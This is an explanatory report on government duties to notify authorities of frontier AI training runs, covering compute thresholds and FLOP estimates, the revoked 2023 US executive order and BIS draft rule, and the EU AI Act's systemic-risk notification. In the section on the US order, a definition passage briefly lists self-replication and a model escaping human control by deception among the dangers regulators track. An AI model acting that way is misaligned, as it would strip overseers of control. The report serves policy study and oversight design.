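# Government-Mandated Notifications About Frontier AI Training Runs

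## What a training-run notification is and when a run crosses a legal threshold

A training-run notification is a report that an AI developer must send to a public authority about the computation used to train a model. Governments have created this duty only for the largest general-purpose models, usually called frontier models. The United States imposed one by executive order in 2023 and later revoked it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws with their own reporting duties, and China requires developers to file certain AI services with the state. The rules differ on who must report, when they must do so, and what officials may do with the report. The American and European rules both determine which developers are covered mainly by how much computation the training run uses.

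### Training runs and the reasons for reporting them

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed architecture. During a training run, computers pass data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual length of a leading run as two to four months. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, and in July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of models and chips, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

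Until recently, governments learned of a frontier training run when the company announced the finished model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argued that this forces officials to respond in a hurry and perhaps overreact. With advance notice, government testers can reserve staff for the weeks when training ends, and cyber agencies can help protect the data and machines from spies and saboteurs during the run. Governments also want some assurance that nobody is conducting a secret or badly secured run on their territory. When the American notification requirement took effect, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, complaining that "giant experiments are running with effectively zero outside oversight or regulation".

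Companies have reason to be wary of sharing details of a training run, since its dates hint at release dates, the amount of computation hints at costs, and security details could help an attacker. Belfield proposes sending the sensitive parts only to the government and publishing the rest. He thinks the paperwork is a small burden because a company about to spend months on a run already knows when, where and how it will do so.

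### Four kinds of duty

Discussions of AI regulation often run together four duties that have quite different effects:

- Notification: the developer sends information to an authority, which need not approve anything.
- Filing before launch: the developer submits a product or service to an authority before offering it to the public. China's rules for generative AI are the main example.
- Public disclosure: the developer publishes information, whether or not an authority also receives it.
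- Licensing: an activity may not begin or continue until an authority has approved it.

If the authority does not respond, a developer that has notified it of a training run can go ahead, but one that has applied for a licence must wait. A requirement to file before the run starts can be either notification or licensing, depending on whether officials may refuse the filing.

A proposal can require a government evaluation before release without being a licensing scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an American plan for a compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the center missed its deadline. A single law can also combine several duties. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose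 AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and developers of all general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content.

### The moments at which a duty arises

Any of seven points in a model's life can trigger a reporting duty. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows at each point up to the end of training. Most of the table's examples of duties come from *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), and from the text of a proposed US rule in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

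| Moment | What the developer knows | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Rough size of the model 3–12 months ahead; final configuration in the last two weeks | Quarterly notice of runs planned within six months (proposed US rule) |
| Start | Actual performance of the chips | Duties for anyone who has "begun training" a large enough model (California) |
| Crossing a threshold | Running total of computation | Notice within two weeks (EU) |
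| End of training | Final total; abilities open to full testing | Results of safety tests (2023 US order) |
| Internal use | How staff and company systems use the model | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments (California) |
| Release | The finished product | Filing before launch (China) |
| Incident | What went wrong, perhaps only in part | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |

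Early notice gives officials time but relies on guesses, while late notice is accurate but arrives after the developer has spent the money and has the model. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notice when the developer commits its chips to the run, which is days to two weeks before training. By then the developer can confidently estimate the total computation but has not yet used most of it. They would add a fuller report after training, when the model can be tested.

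The moments do not always come in this order. A company may use an early version of a model internally while training continues, or push a released model over a threshold by training it further. Some developers may also be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model indefinitely and the run has no clear start or end. A duty tied to "the start of training" would then be hard to apply.

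### How much computation a run takes

The legal threshold is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. FLOP measures total work, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. There are two ways to estimate a run's total, both short enough to do by hand.

One starts from the design of the model. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of data,

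training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six comes from the two halves of each training step. Running a token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about four. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

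6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order and the California and New York laws. Its developer would have to report to the EU but would have no obligations under California's law if it had trained nothing larger.

The formula leaves out a small share of the operations. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 in a detailed count by Erben and colleagues. The architecture makes a bigger difference. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only part of the network, and the formula counts only the parameters active for that token. If our trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters per token, the total would drop to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly under the EU threshold.

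The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40%, then, 100,000 such chips perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

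and reach 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days. They need ten times as long, about 29 days, to reach 10^26. The same sum for the other two clusters mentioned above, supposing that one run had every chip to itself, shows how much the size of the cluster matters:

| H100 chips, at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 18 days | 177 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
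| 700,000 | 10 hours | 4 days |

These times double at 20% utilisation and shrink by a third at 60%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which typically doubles the chip's speed, would roughly halve them.

If a developer with 100,000 chips reported a run two weeks after it passed 10^25 FLOP, the run would have reached almost 6 × 10^25 FLOP by then. The EU rule partly avoids this delay because its two-week period can also start when the developer learns that the model will pass the threshold, and a company that has booked the chips generally knows that before training begins.

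The two methods of estimating computation usually agree, but their results can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. An outside estimate of 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't establish whether a run crossed 10^26. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures so that officials can compare them, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Each law also has its own rule on which computation to count, for example whether to include later fine-tuning or the production of artificial training data.

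### The case for counting compute

Legislators who want notice *before* a model exists have few things to measure, because test scores and user numbers come too late. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) centred their defence of compute thresholds on the fact that a developer can estimate the total compute from its own plans before the run starts. The figure is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it against usage records without seeing the data or the design of the model. Developers have little reason to cut compute just to stay under a threshold, because with a given method less compute generally means a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small firms and universities, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a single 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million, on what they called an optimistic assumption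 about rental prices.

They considered compute only "a very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. They concluded that a threshold should work as a first filter. It can trigger a notification and closer study, whose results should then decide which precautions the developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warned against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

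### What the count misses

The oldest objection to a fixed compute threshold is that increasingly capable models will fall below it as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks how better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same abilities with less computation.

Distillation is a more direct way to stay below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating what a model can do in use from the original training run. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model for particular tasks, also takes little computation, typically under 1% of the original amount according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That share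 has been changing, however. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore computation after the main run because there was so little of it, but within a year the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the budget for its R1 model on that later stage.

A model also uses computation when somebody runs it, and using more can improve its results without extra training. The model can reason at length before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU AI Act nor the 2023 US order attached any duty to computation used this way. He suggests that an ability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold difference would put such a model below every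 threshold discussed here.

A threshold can also cover too many models. Training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about 17 months of growth. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 there were 33 public ones, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*. The first above 10^26 was probably Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission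 had not committed to any change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

I think these objections weaken the case for notification less than they weaken the case for using compute to decide which models are safe.

A missed notification is more serious than an unnecessary one, which means some paperwork for a large company. Officials may never hear of a distilled model that is as capable as a reportable one, so a law needs a criterion besides training compute. The EU AI Act lets the Commission place a model in the most demanding class because of its abilities or impact, whatever its training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly concludes that compute is a useful threshold but should not be the only one, partly because it does not measure how widely people will use a model.

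### What an official would want to know about a planned run

A total in FLOP tells an official that a run deserves attention, and little else. Belfield's list of what companies could share before training, together with the technical evidence that Erben and colleagues would require, yields eight items against which to judge any notification:

- Developer: which company is responsible, who owns the computing cluster, and where it is.
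- Compute: the expected total, the number and type of chips, and the dates on which training should begin and end.
- Data: how much there is and of what kind, including any biological sequences, and what the developer has done to keep out sabotaged material.
- Method: the architecture, the stages of training, and any other model whose outputs go into the run.
- Expected abilities: what the developer predicts the model will be able to do, and whether that comes near a level the company itself regards as dangerous.
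- Planned tests: which internal and outside teams will examine the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.
- Security: how the developer will protect the run and the model weights, the finished parameters, which are all a thief needs to have the model.
- Conditions for stopping: what the developer will monitor during training, and which results would make it pause or abandon the run.

Regulators can check several of these items against one another. For example, a developer that reserves 100,000 H100s for ninety days of training but forecasts a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need to explain the discrepancy, because at 40% utilisation those chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

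## The 2023 US executive order and the reporting rule that was never finished

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI that affected most federal departments. A few paragraphs of section 4.2 dealt with reporting training runs (Federal Register, 2023). They instructed the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, rather than the companies, and gave her 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to make developers report.

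### What section 4.2 required

Paragraph (a)(i) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a dual-use foundation model, the order's name for a broadly capable model that could pose serious security risks. They had to keep the government informed about three subjects:

- Training: any current or planned work on such a model, and the physical and digital protection of the training process.
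- Weights: who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company guards them.
- Tests: the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report any test results they had on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never tested its model for biological risks had no results on them to report.

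Paragraph (a)(ii) required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if they only rented it out and developed no models themselves. Paragraph (c) required Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report any foreign customer that used their machines for a large training run, because foreign developers might rent American chips without falling under the other duties. Paragraph (c) relied on separate emergency powers against malicious cyber activity.

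The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally learns without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards that block dangerous requests.

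Nobody can test a planned model's abilities, so paragraph (b) required Commerce to set technical thresholds. It also supplied interim thresholds, which applied to "any model" above them. The bureau that later drafted the permanent rule kept the main figures but changed the description of a cluster.

| What is covered | Interim threshold (October 2023) | Proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
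| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | The same, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second at peak, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20, with links above 300 gigabits per second; no mention of a single data centre |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because models of DNA or proteins are much smaller than general chatbots. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could in theory complete a run at the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds.

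That cluster corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit quoted earlier, thought the cluster threshold was too high. In its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), it calculated that a cluster of this size could perform 10^26 operations in 11 days at full speed. It suggested lowering the threshold to 10^19 operations per second, roughly the speed a developer needs to finish such a run within a quarter. A developer whose cluster fell below the original threshold would still have had to report the run, but officials would have had no separate record of the machines to check the report against.

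### The Defense Production Act

A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the President demand information and reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The President had delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls.

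Biden used only the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which is much milder than the Title I power for which the Act is best known. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I lets the government push its orders to the front of a company's queue and, more controversially, force companies to accept contracts.

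Even so, this was a new use of section 705. BIS had mostly used it for one-off studies of particular industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994, according to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). The existing regulations required a company to answer only when BIS sent it a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024), whereas the order called for reports with no end date.

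Republicans in Congress objected to this use of the Act. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation recounts one exchange, from a hearing in June 2024, in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that Congress had intended the Act to secure munitions in wartime. He said the country was not at war and AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo answered that modern defence depends on AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones as well as tanks and missiles. The foundation disagreed, arguing that the Act exists to raise production of whatever is scarce, that AI was not scarce, and that a reporting duty would not produce more of it.

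Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the critics had a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act outside military production, for example to supply California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Section 705 also does not prohibit repeated surveys.

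Another objection was that reporting would turn into a system of permits. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) quoted Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, saying the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right about the order's text, which did not require companies to wait for an answer before training.

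No court settled the matter. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the reporting duty could sue, and the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told reporters that his party preferred to legislate. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. Without such a law, a later president could cancel the executive order on the first day in office, which was a more practical concern than a lawsuit.

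### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It did not name the companies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that major AI developers and computing providers had responded.

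Raimondo announced the survey at Stanford University that same day. She said companies would report every time they trained a new large language model, but the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* noted that she did not say what the government might do with the information. In practice the survey was a single round of questions, which BIS later called a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

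Some of the survey's questions are known because the Software & Information Industry Association asked BIS to change them in an October 2024 comment. It wanted companies to be able to give fuller answers on several points. SIIA (2024) thought the survey put too much weight on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, when the better question was often whether it had the right safeguards. It also thought the questions overstated the role of outside evaluators, who rarely decide whether a model is fit for release. The survey evidently also asked for scores on general benchmarks and for tests of dangerous abilities. By asking about pauses, BIS was already asking about conditions for stopping a run, which the order does not mention.

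The companies' answers are not public. Holmes, a journalist, asked NIST for the filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had reported. The public record of his request, *AI disclosures* (2024), contains a reply from NIST but no company documents. Eight months after the survey, BIS said only that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds.

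### The rule BIS proposed in September 2024

BIS announced a permanent system on 9 September 2024 and published it two days later in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have applied to American companies and their foreign branches, US citizens and permanent residents, and any individual in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or if they planned to do either within six months.

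The first notice would be little more than an email identifying the planned activity. The details would come later, in answers to questions from BIS.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of current activities and those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete filing | 14 days after BIS points out the gap |
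| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions possible |
| Confirmation that there is nothing further to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters |

Companies that had answered the January survey would have reported only what had changed since.

The six-month window would give early warning of runs planned well ahead. A run due to start on 1 October would appear in the April notice and again in July. But a run decided on shortly before it starts could go unreported until it is over. Suppose a developer decides on 20 April, just after the April notice, to begin training on 1 May with 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The run would pass 10^26 FLOP on about 30 May, but BIS would not learn of it until 15 July. The company would then have another 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

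BIS's questions had to cover the order's three subjects and any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The draft added that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Of the eight items in the previous section, the named topics cover the developer and its security well, but they do not mention training data, the method, the abilities the developer expects or its conditions for stopping. The open-ended clause would have let BIS ask about all of these, but companies could not have known in advance what they would have to disclose.

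The draft was also unclear about what counts as one run. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including later fine-tuning, but did not specify whether a main run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP followed by 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training was one run above the threshold or two runs below it.

BIS promised to treat the answers as confidential business information. Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together.

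### What companies and safety groups wanted changed

Industry mainly wanted fewer reports. SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked for one or two a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions, a list of activities that don't count as training, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024). According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to answer. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself.

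All three trade groups thought BIS had underestimated the work. They divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The Chamber called this a maximum, although the average would rise if fewer companies had to report. It listed the staff who would have to contribute, including data-centre managers, model testers and lawyers. None of the groups gave its own estimate. Even if the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees, a small expense compared with the training run.

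The industry's security concerns had more substance. Under the draft, companies would send their notices to an ordinary email address. SIIA warned against encrypting a sensitive attachment and then emailing the password separately, because anyone who broke into the recipient's inbox would get both. A government file on where every leading American model is kept and how it is protected would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

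Safety groups worried that BIS would get too little information and get it too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out that a company could start a risky run just after filing its quarterly report. MIRI (2024) wanted companies to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made a similar request in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* and suggested a voluntary reporting channel for employees and outsiders. The Future of Life Institute asked for one week's notice of unforeseen dangerous abilities.

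The Future of Life Institute also wanted raw test data, because an average can hide the most worrying results. In its hypothetical example, 100 biologists test whether a model helps with building a weapon. The model might improve their performance by 10% on average, but by 20% for ten of them and not at all for another ten. The institute's other proposals went well beyond developer reporting and included a national registry of large collections of advanced chips.

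Commenters also disagreed about the compute threshold. MIRI called training compute an imperfect measure but the best available, and asked BIS to update the threshold regularly. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds as the trigger for reporting.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. BIS had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the new administration's spring agenda still listed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage".

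Revoking the order did not repeal the survey power in section 705, but that power depends on Congress regularly renewing the Defense Production Act. Most of the Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived it that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), which does not list section 705 among the few provisions exempt from expiry. The report's 2026 update gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026.

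The government has continued to use the Act and to survey industry. In October 2026, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported a plan to raise fuel production under the Act. In November, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing and related techniques.

The Trump administration had also considered using the Act on an AI company, and far more forcefully than Biden did. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant the compulsory powers of Title I. Rozenshtein also noted the irony that Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty "overreach", and observed that Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law did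 not cover AI at all.

### What officials could have done with the reports

Because the legal basis was a defence statute, BIS justified each question by how the answers would help the military. It said that knowing who was building large models would help officials decide whether to support the development of particular kinds of model. Test results and security details would show which models were reliable enough for military equipment. Evidence of dangerous abilities would help the defence industry prepare for enemies who had the same abilities.

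Suppose a company had reported that its new model gave novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. BIS could have demanded further answers within a week, and section 705 would have allowed it to inspect records or question staff under oath. The Pentagon could have declined to buy the model. Officials could have begun work on countermeasures and urged the company to delay release. The President could have published the finding if secrecy would harm the national defence. But neither the order nor the proposed rule gave anyone the power to halt training, require stronger safeguards or prevent the release. Companies faced civil and criminal penalties for refusing to answer, but not for carrying on after truthfully reporting an alarming result.

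The reports would still have been useful, especially over several years. BIS could have learned which warnings deserved attention by comparing each company's forecasts with what the company later built. Bullock considered this experience one of the main benefits, since any stricter regulation would need officials who understood the information. Such expertise was scarce. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reported that some people working with NIST doubted that it had the money or skill to finish its testing standards on time.

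Some supporters openly hoped the reports would do more than inform the government. MIRI wrote that they could help the government to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development". It asked BIS to find out how each cluster's operator would shut the cluster down and who had authority to order it. The proposed rule would have let BIS collect this information, but not order a shutdown itself.

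## The EU's notification for models with systemic risk

The EU adopted a reporting duty three months before BIS published its draft rule, as part of the AI Act, a law on AI products of all kinds. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

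The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the rules took effect, largely determine how the duty works in practice. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Two classes of general-purpose model

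The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. The harm could be to public health, security or fundamental rights, for example. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not count, however much computation its training took.

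Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent.

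A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still legally count as having systemic risk, but its developer does not have to report it. The Commission currently interprets the law as requiring notification only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when a developer heavily modifies a model already classified as having systemic risk.

### When the two weeks begin

The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

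For a large training run, the second starting point nearly always comes first, as the Act's preamble notes. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines and tells developers to estimate the total training compute before they start. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to report it.

The developer in the previous section decides on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, and would have told BIS only on 15 July. Under the EU rules, it must notify the Commission by 4 May. The run would cross 10^25 FLOP late on 3 May, so the Commission would learn of it at about the time the run became legally significant.

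A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected use of computation, during training and afterwards. If later fine-tuning will take the total past 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts when the developer knows this will happen.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main "pre-training" run as further development of the same model. This partly solves the problem of continuous training, since nobody has to decide when one run ends and the next begins. It also apparently allows a company to improve a single base model for years after notifying the Commission only once.

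### What goes into the total

Unlike the American draft, the EU rules make clear that developers must add later fine-tuning to the main run, along with any other computation that contributes to the model's abilities before release. The European Commission lists the main cases:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly changes the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
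| Generating private artificial training data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Training a "parent" model used for distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, presumably falls under the rule on private synthetic data. If so, the compute used to generate the attempts counts toward the notification threshold, along with the compute used to train on them.

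The treatment of distillation is the most generous part of the list. Suppose a developer has a dense model with a trillion parameters, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and uses it to write a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model with 100 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total for the small model is

2 × 10^12 × 10^12 + 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

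or about a quarter of the threshold. The 9 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the large model do not count. But if the developer generated ten trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth, the discarded text would count too. Generation alone would then take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the small model would be reportable.

Developers may estimate total compute from the model's design or from the hardware, using the two formulas in the first section. The guidelines illustrate the hardware method with a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at 50% utilisation, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the systemic-risk threshold corresponds to about 5.6 million chip-hours. Operations in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic count equally, so switching to the faster 8-bit format does not reduce the compute counted.

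The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is one reason developers just under the threshold have to keep monitoring.

A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the developer's duties if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^25. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company may therefore have to report a modification that would be exempt if it knew the original compute. The Commission expects few companies to reach either limit for now.

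### What the developer sends

The notification itself can be very short. According to the guidelines, it should cover two points in particular:

- the estimated training compute, to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP;
- how the developer arrived at the estimate, including any approximations.

An earlier European Commission page on filing notifications gave developers a dedicated email address and offered them guidance. The Commission now requires them to file through EU SEND, a platform meant to keep documents confidential and prove who sent them, and provides a template with an explanatory notice in every official EU language. Requests for reassessment, incident reports and the safety documents described below go through the same platform. American trade groups had also wanted BIS to offer a more secure filing method than email.

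Of the eight items an official would want to know about a planned run, the notification reliably covers the developer's identity and the total compute. An estimate based on hardware may also reveal the number of chips and the length of the run. The developer does not have to describe the training data, the abilities it expects, its planned tests, its security or the results that would make it stop. The BIS questionnaire would have covered more. In the EU, the main purpose of the notification is to make the regulator aware of the model, after which the heavier duties apply.

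Developers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model when the requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to report it. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Arguing that a model belongs in the ordinary class

A developer may attach arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects developers to support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises them to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model will use. A developer that contests the systemic-risk classification is therefore expected to disclose far more about its training run than one that accepts it.

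The Commission decides whether the developer's evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and anything else that affects the model's abilities. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. The duties for models with systemic risk apply in the meantime, so objecting does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

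A company can't cite safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to argue that its model is harmless. In the Commission's view, the risk is still there and the safeguards are part of managing it. The 2023 US order treated safeguards the same way.

The standard set by "the most advanced models" rises as the technology improves. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier when GPT-4 came out in 2023, but by late 2026 its developer would have a fair chance of showing that it does not pose systemic risk. The procedure therefore reduces the effect of a threshold that has become too low, but it requires a separate case for each model, and the developer bears the burden of proof.

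### Models that nobody reported

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model whose developer failed to notify it, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model acquired high-impact capabilities, and the developer may face a fine.

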